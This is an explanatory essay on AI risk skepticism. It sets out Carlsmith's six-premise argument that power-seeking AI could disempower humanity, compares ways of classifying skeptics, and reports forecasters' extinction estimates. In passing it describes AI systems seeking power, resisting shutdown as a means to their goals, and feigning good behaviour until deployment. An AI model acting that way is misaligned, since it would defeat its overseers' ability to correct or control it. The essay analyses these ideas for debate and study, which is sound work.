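# AI risk skepticism: what it means and which claims about dangerous AI it doubts

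## The argument that skeptics doubt

AI risk skepticism is doubt about the argument that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would at some stage take control, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the worry its best-known modern form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Philosophers and AI researchers have reworked the argument several times since, partly in reply to critics. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI safety, presents the version that is easiest to examine piece by piece. It divides the argument into six premises and gives a probability for each.

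### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence means a system that greatly exceeds people in nearly all of them. Researchers disagree about where AGI begins. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues define it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and propose to check for it with the kinds of cognitive tests that psychologists give to people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects that standard, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. It also rejects a looser definition from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that AGI can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can. A predicted date for AGI is only as clear as the definition behind it, so the disagreement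 matters for forecasts. It matters less for the argument about danger, because Carlsmith's version of that argument doesn't use the term.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The latter includes futures in which people survive but can never again decide what happens to them. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" used interchangeably both in warnings and in replies to them, and they would reserve "existential" mainly for extinction. Carlsmith's argument needs the wider sense because it ends in disempowerment, which humanity might survive.

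Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want. It differs from ordinary malfunction. A system that loses money trading shares because it misjudged a price was incompetent, but its objective, to make money, was the right one. A misaligned system may competently pursue something nobody asked for. Carlsmith compares the incompetent system to an employee who gives a bad presentation, and the misaligned one to an employee who steals from the company.

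A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a harm could come about. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, highlights threat modeling as one practice for managing AI risk, according to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*. P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The number alone is not very informative, because two people can give the same figure with different outcomes, deadlines and assumptions in mind.

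### Two pathways to catastrophe

Swoboda and colleagues divide the routes from AI to extinction into two kinds. In one, people cause the harm, by accident or on purpose, and AI makes it easier. The main worry is weapons. In 2022 researchers showed that an AI system for finding therapeutic molecules could just as easily generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some of them possibly deadlier than any known. Language models might also give people without the training expert knowledge about pathogens, at a time when gene synthesis is getting cheaper. These harms don't require an AI that has its own aims, or even one that is very general.

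The other pathway involves an AI system that pursues goals in conflict with human interests and that people cannot stop. This is the more prominent concern in the literature, and most skeptical arguments target it. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, call it the Problem of Power-Seeking and review it as one of two influential arguments for catastrophic risk. It differs from other technological dangers because the system would work against the people trying to contain it. Carlsmith observes that nuclear contamination, by contrast, is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

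Someone can think the second pathway is far-fetched and still be very worried about the first. Carlsmith's estimate excludes misuse, so even lowering it to zero would not show that AI is safe.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument starts from AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world. That model is accurate enough to represent what they would gain from having power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. They don't have to be superintelligent or hate anyone.

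All six premises have a deadline of 2070. Each probability is conditional on all the earlier premises being true. The right-hand column shows the running product of these probabilities.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
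| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| 5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
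| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The chance that all six premises hold is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on, which gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05, or about 5%. Critics from both directions have questioned whether people can put sensible numbers into such a calculation.

Carlsmith based his estimate for the first premise on existing forecasts of AI progress. He gave the incentives premise 80% because he expected planning and strategic awareness to help with much of the work that people want AI to do. The remaining 20% mostly covers the possibility that companies will get by with collections of narrow, specialized systems. Carlsmith was wary of his own intuition here, because claims that an AI will need a certain human ability to do a human task have often been wrong.

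Most of the technical dispute is about premise 3. With current methods, developers search for a system that scores well on behavior they can measure, and they neither directly control nor fully understand the objectives it ends up with. Carlsmith thought it would be very difficult to build a useful system that would never seek power on any input. But the premise covers only the inputs a system actually receives after release, and he was much less certain that preventing power-seeking on those would be difficult. Developers can select strongly against the power-seeking they observe, limit what the system has access to, and test it before release. A system might pretend to be better behaved than it is, but only if it cares about being deployed and nobody catches it. Carlsmith therefore gave the premise a probability of 40%, though many readers of the AI safety literature would expect a figure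 near the top of the scale.

The next two premises concern how the rest of the world responds. The damage in question, a trillion dollars, is roughly that of six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith expected smaller accidents to come first and serve as warnings, which accounts for much of the 35% chance that damage on that scale never happens. If it does happen, the table still gives a 60% chance that the machines do not take over. Serious accidents helped turn several countries away from nuclear power, and most of the world has not pursued human cloning. On the other hand, competition may push less careful developers ahead of careful ones, and a system with long-term goals may behave well only until it no longer has to. Carlsmith considers the sixth premise nearly certain, but a reader who expects the systems that took over to build something good would have reason to doubt it.

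Carlsmith was not confident in these estimates. Low and high inputs moved the total between about 1% and about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. The 5% is also a lower bound of sorts, since an AI could disempower humanity without every premise being true. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), a post about moving to one of the companies that build the most advanced AI, he gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology would destroy the future of the human species. That figure has no 2070 deadline and is not tied to the six premises, so it isn't directly comparable to the two earlier estimates.

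In 2021 the first premise was a forecast about machines in the distant future. By December 2026 the leading AI models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or longer. They have settled famous open problems in mathematics. They write most of the code at the companies that develop them and do a growing share of the research there. The methods for aligning and monitoring them are still imperfect.

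### The ideas behind the premises

This chain relies heavily on three older ideas. The first, the orthogonality thesis, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Carlsmith suggests, for example, that a system programmed to lose at chess won't begin trying to win as it gets smarter. The thesis undercuts the hope that a very intelligent system would have to be good, which matters for premises 3 and 6. But Bostrom claims only that such combinations are possible in principle, which doesn't imply anything about the goals real training tends to produce.

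Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as survival and resources. A system that has been switched off can't finish its task, whatever that task is. The argument uses this claim to get from a system with slightly wrong goals to one that resists correction, and premises 3 and 4 depend heavily on it. Researchers have since tried to test the claim.

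An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing progress in which AI systems build better AI systems. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965, and many models of how it might happen have followed. Swoboda and colleagues include it in their reconstruction of the argument as the step that yields a superintelligence no human can outwit. Carlsmith deliberately puts less weight on it. Faster progress would leave less time to learn from accidents, and so would make premise 5 more likely, but his argument does not require it. A convincing case against an intelligence explosion would therefore defeat the version in Swoboda and colleagues but only weaken Carlsmith's.

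### Doubting one link

Because the probabilities of the premises are multiplied together, a skeptic can accept five of them and still reject the conclusion. Lowering premise 5 from 40% to 4%, with the others unchanged, reduces the total to about 0.5%. The doubt has to be strong, though, because halving one premise only halves the total, and a 2.5% chance of existential catastrophe would alarm most people about as much as a 5% chance.

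Open Philanthropy asked for reviews of the report, and Carlsmith collected the reviewers' probabilities in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), a post to which he later added more reviews. The reviewers' estimates of the overall risk differ widely. The philosopher David Thorstad put it at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Thorstad put the probability that APS systems would arrive at 75%, but that of premise 3 at 0.1% and premise 5 at 0.5%. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put the overall risk above 77% and wrote in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that 5% was much too low.

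Two reviewers, the philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer, both put the total risk at about 2%, but for different reasons. Wallace gave only a 10% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, though he thought serious damage was almost certain (95%) if misaligned systems were tempting to deploy. The engineer gave 90% for feasibility and 10% for serious damage, expecting early warnings to prompt a response. If APS systems do become feasible by then, Wallace's remaining figures multiply to about 17% (with no discount for premise 6, which he left blank), and the engineer's to only about 2.5%.

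The number of steps the argument is divided into also affects which doubts are visible. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates the argument in four claims: some systems become capable enough to be dangerous, some of those develop misaligned goals, some of the misaligned ones seek power, and the result is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith combines the second and third claims in premise 3. Separating them makes it easier to identify a skeptic who fully expects AI systems to develop misaligned goals but doubts that those goals would lead them to seek power.

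The evidence that would change a skeptic's mind depends on which premise the skeptic doubts. Measured performance and forecasts are relevant to premise 1. Premise 2 is about what companies build and customers buy, and the spread of AI agents since 2021 is strong evidence for it. Researchers can run experiments on existing models to study premises 3 and 4, though a stronger system may not behave like a weaker one. Premise 5 depends on how much power intelligence brings, and on how quickly governments and companies react once something has gone badly wrong. The evidence on both is mostly historical and concerns other technologies. No experiment would settle premise 6, because it is about which futures are worth having.

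## What the term AI risk skepticism means

The published definitions of AI risk skepticism come mostly from people who think the skeptics are wrong. Several are by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety. He defines skeptics by how far their views are from those of safety researchers. Skeptics could also be defined by which claim about dangerous AI they doubt, and the two approaches often give different results for the same person.

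### How the term developed

Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, dates his first use of "AGI risk skepticism" to 2014 and of "AI risk denier" to 2015. The earlier phrase comes from Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for making AGI safe that appeared online in December 2014. They call a risk catastrophic if it might kill ten million people or more, and they describe two ways AGI could become that dangerous. People might hand over more and more decisions until they could no longer replace the machines, or the machines might suddenly become far more numerous or intelligent. In this setting, skepticism about AGI risk means doubting that AGI poses a catastrophic risk of this kind.

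*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) classifies the ways an AI could become dangerous by timing (before or after release) and by cause (malice, mistake, the environment, or changes the system makes to itself). In passing, it uses a harsher term than "skeptics", mentioning "AI risk deniers, comprised of critics of AI Safety research", and cites two of them, Richard Loosemore and Mark Waser. According to Yampolskiy, they argue that the supposed dangers are side effects of how someone might build an AI, so those dangers may never appear in the systems people actually build. He replies that this argument does not apply to an AI that someone deliberately makes malevolent.

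That is true, but it concerns the pathway in which people cause the harm. Loosemore's paper claimed to find fallacies in the theory of AI motivation. Someone can accept that a terrorist might build a malevolent AI and still doubt that a well-meant one would turn against its makers. The 2021 survey also argues that malevolent AI makes the denialist's position "scientifically unsound". That is true only of a denialist who thinks that no AI could ever be dangerous in anyone's hands.

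### Skeptic, denier and AI safety skeptic

By 2021, "AI risk" had taken on a broader meaning. Yampolskiy uses it for both short-term and long-term concerns, from privacy and discrimination to extinction. His survey defines skeptics as people who dismiss or doubt the AI safety community's consensus about superintelligence. They may doubt that the dangers will materialize, that the effects would be as severe as claimed, or that safety research is a practical use of resources. Deniers are a more extreme group who reject any concern at all, even about systems already in use.

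Yampolskiy adapts a second definition of denial from Wikipedia's article on climate change denial. It covers any denial, dismissal or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk. Denial can be implicit, as when a research group accepts the science but does not act on it. Yampolskiy calls denying risk from existing systems "pure denialism", but he counts doubt about future superintelligent systems as skepticism because the evidence is weaker and nobody can yet test such a system.

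He also introduces the term "AI safety skeptic" for someone who accepts that the risk is real but doubts that anyone can make AI safe, in theory or at least in practice. The similar names are confusing, because an AI safety skeptic is usually more worried than the average safety researcher.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a longer survey, drops the consensus from its definitions of skeptic and denier and distinguishes the two mostly by attitude.

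| Term | 2021 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | Doubts the safety community's consensus on superintelligence | Accepts that AI poses some risk, doubts its extent and favors more research |
| Denier | Rejects any concern about AI risk, including risk from existing systems | Dismisses the dangers, or holds that the benefits far outweigh them |
| AI safety skeptic | Accepts the risk but doubts that safe AI is achievable | No separate class |

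Both versions misclassify some people. Someone who considers today's chatbots harmless but expects a superintelligence to kill everyone would be a pure denialist under the 2021 rule, even though they accept the whole argument for existential risk. An executive who thinks catastrophe is a serious possibility but considers cures for disease worth the risk fits the 2023 description of a denier fairly well. But this executive accepts that the risk exists and disagrees only about how much of it is acceptable.

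The surveys also differ on whom to confront. In 2021 Yampolskiy wrote that it was important to call out instances of AI risk denialism. The 2023 survey opens by praising skepticism as informed and grounded in critical inquiry, but closes by urging people to call out instances of AI risk skepticism. Its conclusion refers to "unmitigated" and "unchecked" skepticism, so it may mean only the careless kind, though it has no separate term for that.

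An early case shows how imprecise the labels are. In 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, had a panel look into worries that people might lose control of intelligent machines. The panel reviewed earlier writing about an intelligence explosion and work on principles for guiding autonomous systems. Its interim report, by Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, recorded overall skepticism about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and large-scale loss of control. It also recommended explaining to the public that radical outcomes were unlikely.

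Yampolskiy quotes this report as an example directly after defining deniers, and later suggests that a "de-biased" version of its recommendation could help reduce denialism. But by his own definitions, the panel's members were skeptics, not deniers. They doubted particular predictions about future machines. They also reviewed how to guide autonomous systems, which people who reject any concern about such systems don't usually do. Their doubts may have been reasonable in 2009 but wrong about 2026, and calling them deniers makes that possibility hard to express.

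### The missing consensus

The 2021 definition assumes there is a consensus for the skeptic to reject. Yampolskiy points to open letters with thousands of signatures, industry coalitions and new research centers. These are good evidence of wide agreement that AI risks deserve money and attention, but much weaker evidence of agreement that a superintelligence would probably be catastrophic, since someone could sign such a letter while thinking the chance was small. The same survey reports that most mainstream AI researchers were skeptical, and that AI safety began outside universities for that reason.

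Yampolskiy argues that an AI researcher isn't automatically an expert on AI safety, just as an expert on cement may not know where to put emergency exits. This is a fair point, but people seldom go into AI safety unless they already take the danger seriously, so their agreement counts for less than agreement among, say, chemists.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy suggest a possible reason why poor skeptical arguments keep circulating. If only people who find the first arguments for AI risk convincing stay to hear the deeper ones, nearly everyone who knows the deeper arguments will believe in the risk. Almost everyone who has heard the standard reply to a given skeptic will therefore think the skeptic is wrong. The same process would explain equally well how a community could become very sure of a conclusion that its arguments don't support.

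Readers who discussed the 2021 preprint online complained of the same selection bias. They also noticed that Yampolskiy drops the appeal to authority when it stops helping his case. To the objection that most AI researchers aren't worried, he replies that this misrepresents their views and would be irrelevant anyway, because 2 + 2 would not make 5 even if every mathematician believed it. He thus treats deniers as wrong because a consensus is against them, but would treat a majority of AI researchers who disagreed with him as wrong because of the facts. Both could be true, but then the deniers are also wrong because of the facts, and the definition should mention those facts.

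A more general worry in the discussion was that the survey seems to allow no coherent objection. When a problem is hard and information is scarce, some facts will nearly always fit the rival hypothesis better. An honest reasoner can admit this and still think the total evidence favors their own. Participants disagreed about whether the survey was at least useful as a reading list, or whether its citations were likely to be as slanted as its rhetoric.

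Readers also objected to Yampolskiy's argument about very small probabilities. He observes that people who call superintelligence impossible usually still give it some tiny chance, and argues that a tiny chance multiplied by the infinite value of the universe counts against skepticism. This resembles Pascal's Wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes it rational to bet on God however unlikely God's existence is. One objection was that the universe's value isn't infinite because the universe will eventually run down. A more serious problem is that if the stakes were infinite, no evidence short of certainty could justify doubt, and a survey of skeptical arguments would have nothing to examine. The 2023 survey keeps the calculation but acknowledges in its footnotes that the wager is weak.

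The word "denial" also invites a comparison with climate science. Yampolskiy makes it because denial delayed action on warming and could delay safeguards for AI. He thinks AI may leave less room for error. He likens gradual progress to superintelligence to warming of a few degrees over a century, and a sudden jump to warming of 100 degrees in a week. But the charge of climate denial is strong because long records of measurements support climate science. The 2021 survey admits that the evidence on superintelligence is weaker, and Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy note that scientists can measure and predict the climate with more confidence than they can AI. The comparison is fairest for people who deny harm from AI systems already in use.

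Yampolskiy's other main argument is that the burden of proof falls on AI developers, who should have to show that their systems are safe, as makers of ordinary products do. Many skeptics could agree, because whether a company should have to demonstrate safety before releasing a system is a separate question from whether AI is likely to cause an existential catastrophe. A philosopher who doubts that AI will cause one doesn't bear the developer's burden, and may want strict testing for other reasons.

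### Ways of sorting the skeptics

The 2021 survey first classifies the skeptics themselves. It describes some as non-experts and others as experts in the wrong subject. Others, according to the survey, belong to skeptics' organizations and habitually question everything, have not read the literature, have met only weak versions of the argument, or have money and reputation at stake. These categories might explain why a skeptic is wrong, but they are useful only after someone has shown that the skeptic is wrong.

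It then sorts the objections into six categories, which are priorities, technical issues, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. This is an improvement, and the list is broad, but the categories don't correspond to the premises of the argument for AI risk. The technical category contains thirteen objections, including that superintelligence is impossible, that people can always switch a machine off, and that a drive for self-preservation won't appear unless someone programs it. Each of these three is about a different premise. The view that a superintelligence would naturally be benevolent is listed under ethics, although it is a prediction about how machines will behave. The list also includes "AI can't be safe" as a reason not to bother with safety research, although it gives people little reason to be less afraid of AI.

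Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy sort skeptics' arguments by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", under nine headings and a miscellaneous section. The headings include "Crux of Time Illusion", for the view that there is plenty of time, and "Negative Anthropocentricism", for the view that only humans can have certain abilities. They therefore label an argument as mistaken before the reader has seen it. In another heading, "Using History to Predict the Unpredictable Future", they assume that past technologies are a poor guide to AI, which is one of the main points that skeptics and their critics disagree about.

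For example, the survey lists statements from a single 2019 interview with Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, under six of its nine headings, as six kinds of mistake. Shah was fairly optimistic in the interview. He expected AI systems to fail in small ways before they failed disastrously, and thought researchers would notice and correct the problems. His optimism is easier to understand as a connected view about gradual progress and correction. He also belongs to the community whose consensus, in the 2021 survey, is supposed to distinguish skeptics from everyone else.

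Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, sorts skepticism by how people react. In a passage from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which Yampolskiy quotes at length, Russell describes how technical audiences respond when they first hear about AI risk. Some deny that the problem is real. Others deflect, accepting the problem but saying that it is unsolvable, that something else matters more, or that it is better not to mention it. The rest propose a quick fix, such as putting the machine in a box. Russell is more generous than the surveys, since he allows that some of the denials are substantial and that some quick fixes come close to identifying the real difficulty. However, his categories are a coarse way to organize the arguments, because "denial" covers both the person who expects no AGI for centuries and the person who expects it soon and thinks it will be docile.

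The *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, a post on the forum LessWrong whose author disclaims any expertise, instead groups skeptics by the point at which they stop accepting the argument for AI risk, and gives each group a made-up name. The groups match the six premises in Carlsmith's version of the argument quite well, though the post's version, unlike Carlsmith's, requires superintelligence.

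| Group | What they doubt | Closest premise in Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| Fizzlers | That superintelligence will arrive at all, or arrive soon, or arrive before civilization collapses | 1 (feasibility) |
| How-skeptics | That it could take over or destroy the world | 5 (disempowerment) |
| Why-skeptics | That it would want to | 3 (unintended power-seeking) |
| Solvabilists | That people will fail to solve the problem in time | 3 and 5 |
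| Anthropociders | That a takeover by AI would be bad | 6 (existential catastrophe) |

All four schemes can classify an argument made by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. LeCun says that evolution gave people a desire to control resources and influence others because it helped them survive, and that there is no reason to build such drives into a machine. He finds it implausible that engineers could be talented enough to build a robot that destroys everything on its way to fetch coffee, yet too careless to add obvious safeguards. Under the 2021 survey's scheme, this is a technical objection. Russell would presumably call it denial. The 2023 survey answers the same point about survival instincts under "Negative Anthropocentricism". On the LessWrong scheme, LeCun is a why-skeptic who rejects instrumental convergence, so a reader can next check whether systems trained for ordinary tasks start to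 seek power as a means of completing them.

This is the main reason to sort skeptics by the claim they doubt. Sorting this way connects each doubt to the evidence that could change it, and LeCun could accept the description without admitting that he is confused. It also helps prevent replies that address a different doubt from the one raised, as happened when the 2015 paper answered a doubt about motivation with the example of deliberate malice.

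People who give the same low estimate of AI risk can have very different reasons for it. The *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* cites a British poll that asked people who put the existential risk from AI below 1% why they did so. Of these, 34% said that AI would not be able to defeat humanity, 35% said that it would not want to, and 61% expected something else to destroy civilization first. (The figures add up to more than 100%, so some people must have given more than one reason.) It would be odd to call that majority optimists, and reassurance about AI would not address what they fear. This is only one poll, and according to the post, there is little polling on the question.

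The LessWrong scheme has gaps. It covers only existential risk from superintelligence, so it leaves out people who accept the argument but would rather spend money on present harms. Its "outside view" entry, under the fizzlers, mixes reasons for doubting a prediction with reasons for distrusting the people who make it. And many skeptics doubt several steps a little without rejecting any one of them. The post acknowledges this but adds that many skeptics rest their case on a single point.

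### Skeptics about AI and skeptics about its dangers

"AI skeptic" often refers instead to a person who thinks that AI works badly or that its makers exaggerate what it can do. Such a person can still be frightened of AI, because a bad system in charge of something important can do a lot of damage. Yampolskiy includes "Real threat is AI being too dumb and making mistakes" among the objections he leaves for future work. Conversely, someone may be deeply impressed by AI and see no reason to expect a catastrophe.

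The views of Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, show why AI risk skepticism needs to be distinguished from AI skepticism. He and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology", whose effects will take decades to spread through the economy. In a 2026 interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Narayanan said "we're not AI skeptics", though journalists could easily describe their view as AI skepticism. He compared AI's likely importance to that of electricity or the industrial revolutions, and agreed that AI already writes most code. He also called existential threats a valid thing to worry about, and said he was glad people were researching them.

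Narayanan is right to reject the label if it means doubting that AI works, but he could still be an AI *risk* skeptic. He thinks that many bottlenecks lie between rising capability and large effects on the world, good or bad, and that ordinary policymaking can cope. He therefore doubts one step in the argument for existential risk, the step from capability to power. If skeptics are defined by the claim they doubt, he is a moderate AI risk skeptic, and the term is not pejorative. He also fits the 2023 survey's definition, since he accepts that there are dangers and welcomes more research. Mounk wondered whether anything on the scale of electricity should be called normal.

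### Intellectual and politicized skepticism

People also suspect skeptics of having ulterior motives. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, examined this in a 2018 paper, which the institute summarizes in *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*. Baum distinguishes intellectual skepticism, which aims at a better understanding of the subject, from politicized skepticism, which people express in public to achieve something else, such as stopping a law. One statement can serve both purposes, so the two kinds can be hard to tell apart in practice.

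Politicized skepticism follows the example of the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s encouraged the public and officials to believe that scientists had not settled whether smoking caused cancer. The companies could hold off regulation without proving that cigarettes were safe, as long as the science seemed unsettled. Opponents of climate policy later used the same method. They mainly needed to persuade voters and officials, rather than scientists.

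In 2018, Baum found some political use of superintelligence skepticism, but far less than with climate change. Some AI researchers seemed to use it to protect their field's reputation and funding, both of which had suffered when earlier grand predictions failed. Technology companies showed only hints of politicized doubt. Baum expected politicized skepticism to be very effective if companies took it up seriously, partly because uncertainty about a technology that doesn't exist yet is so hard to resolve. Many of the people best placed to judge the danger would also be working for the companies that wanted to avoid regulation. Baum took no position on whether the skeptics were right.

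Baum's companion paper from the same year, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, is about false beliefs. Yampolskiy lists its suggestions for preventing misinformation, which include educating prominent voices and damaging the reputations of people who spread falsehoods, and its suggestions for correcting people afterwards. He then proposes using the preventive measures against AI risk skepticism in general, which extends them considerably. Unlike a false statement about what an experiment found, a low estimate of an uncertain future risk is generally not misinformation, and damaging people's reputations for it would discourage the intellectual skepticism that Baum wanted to protect. Elsewhere in the survey, Yampolskiy says that healthy skepticism keeps scientists honest, and he credits early critics of AI with restraining the field's wilder promises.

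On September 14, 2026, President Donald Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Three weeks later he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force". In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

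The September remark is denial by any of the definitions, at least about extinction. It is less clear that the remark was politicized in Baum's sense. Trump's description of the danger changed within two months, while he continued to oppose strong regulation. He may have started from the policy and fitted his view of the risk to it, or he may have come to take the risk more seriously and still thought that regulation would give China an advantage. We can't tell which from his public statements alone.

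Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can raise and spend without limit), looks more like Baum's corporate pattern, because an industry with profits at stake is trying to prevent a policy. It started in 2025 with backing from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it opposes candidates who favor strict state regulation of AI. But opposing a regulation is different from doubting a risk. A campaign can advertise that a bill would eliminate jobs without making any claim about superintelligence. Baum's term applies only when a campaign encourages doubt about the danger in order to defeat the bill.

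If a company pays an economist to argue that AI could never take over because it would depend on people to run the power stations, the payment is a good reason to check the economist's facts and ask what the argument leaves out. But it has no bearing on whether AI would depend on people in this way. Research on smoking refuted the tobacco companies, and their profits only explain why they kept arguing. Motive matters more when the public has to take someone's word, for example about a company's internal safety tests that no outsider can repeat.

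The same standard has to apply in the other direction, including to the charge that AI companies issue warnings to advertise their products. Yampolskiy acknowledges that, as a safety researcher, he would benefit if the field of AI safety flourished. Since both sides have biases, he suggests giving the evidence for particular claims to juries of scientists from outside the field. Whether AI risk is real is too broad a question for such a jury to make much progress on, but the jury could assess a narrower one, such as whether current training methods produce systems that resist being switched off.

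## Why doubt differs from believing the risk is zero

AI risk skeptics usually think the chance of an AI catastrophe is small, which is a much weaker claim than saying it is zero. Someone who puts it at one in a thousand can still want safety research, testing before release and some regulation, while someone who puts it at zero has no reason to want them for preventing a catastrophe. Evidence also couldn't change the second person's mind. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, the new estimate is the old one multiplied by a factor that depends on the evidence, and zero times any factor is zero.

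### Five attitudes

AI researchers who defend a probability of exactly zero are hard to find. Yann LeCun is the usual example, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists him at "a confident 0%". But Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites a 2023 post by LeCun for a figure below 1% and describes it as "effectively zero". A figure below 1% could be 0.9% or one in a billion, but people seem to round it to zero as they repeat it. Donald Trump's "hoax" remark came closer to claiming that the risk is zero.

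David Thorstad's estimate of one in five million for Carlsmith's argument is a clearer example of a low but nonzero probability, and evidence for any of the argument's premises could raise it.

A third attitude is to give no probability at all. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, received an invitation to a large survey about AI's future, read the questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that useful answers would require funded research into each risk and benefit. This is close to suspended judgment, although someone can refuse a questionnaire and still have a private guess. (Whether such guesses mean anything is a separate dispute.)

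Other people doubt only one of the two pathways to catastrophe. When Field asked AI experts for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one anonymous respondent named the idea that the risk comes from rogue AI. This person worried instead about slow damage to society, including fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons that lead to more military confrontation.

Finally, someone may accept that the risk is real but give it low priority. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) showed AI researchers Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI will do what you ask for rather than what you want. Of the respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think working on it today was more valuable than working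 on other problems.

People can also think the risk is very low and still give it priority. In the forecasting tournament described below, forecasters with very low estimates of AI risk had to divide an extra $10,000 among several threats to humanity, and they gave the largest share to AI. They may have thought that AI risk was small but badly underfunded. A person's estimate of the risk is therefore a poor guide to what they want done about it, so it helps to ask about both.

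### The forecasting tournament

In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, observes that policy debates usually assume these risks are above zero, but participants rarely say what number they start from. The institute has tried to get people to state their numbers.

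Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 169 participants. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over a year or two. The other 89 were experts, many of them on particular threats such as AI, pandemics or nuclear war. Participants refined their forecasts in teams over four stages, wrote out their reasons, and could win money for good forecasts and persuasive arguments. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, so the organizers scored the long-run forecasts partly by how well each person predicted the other participants' answers.

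The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. "Extinction" included any fall in the population to below 5,000, which is still a demanding definition. Many teams argued that an AI would have little reason to hunt down people on remote islands or in the Sahara, but those people could survive even if things went badly. The superforecasters' median rose to 2.13% for an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

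After the tournament, the organizers asked some participants what they would expect if AGI arrived by 2070. The organizers defined AGI roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, or AI that changes the world as much as such a system would.

| Chance of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, in the tournament | 0.38% | 3% |
| From AI by 2100, among those who answered the later survey | 0.225% | 2% |
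| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The superforecasters' median estimate of the risk by 2100 rises from 0.225% to 1% when they assume AGI by 2070. Anyone who held both medians could give AGI by 2070 a probability of at most about 22%, because a higher probability would push the overall risk above 0.225%. The medians may come from different people, so this is only a rough guide to what a typical superforecaster believed. Much of their doubt in 2022 seems to have been about whether AGI would arrive in time, and fast progress could weaken that part of it.

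There are also reasons to distrust the experts' figure. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and treats AI as a major threat. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* also pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusual.

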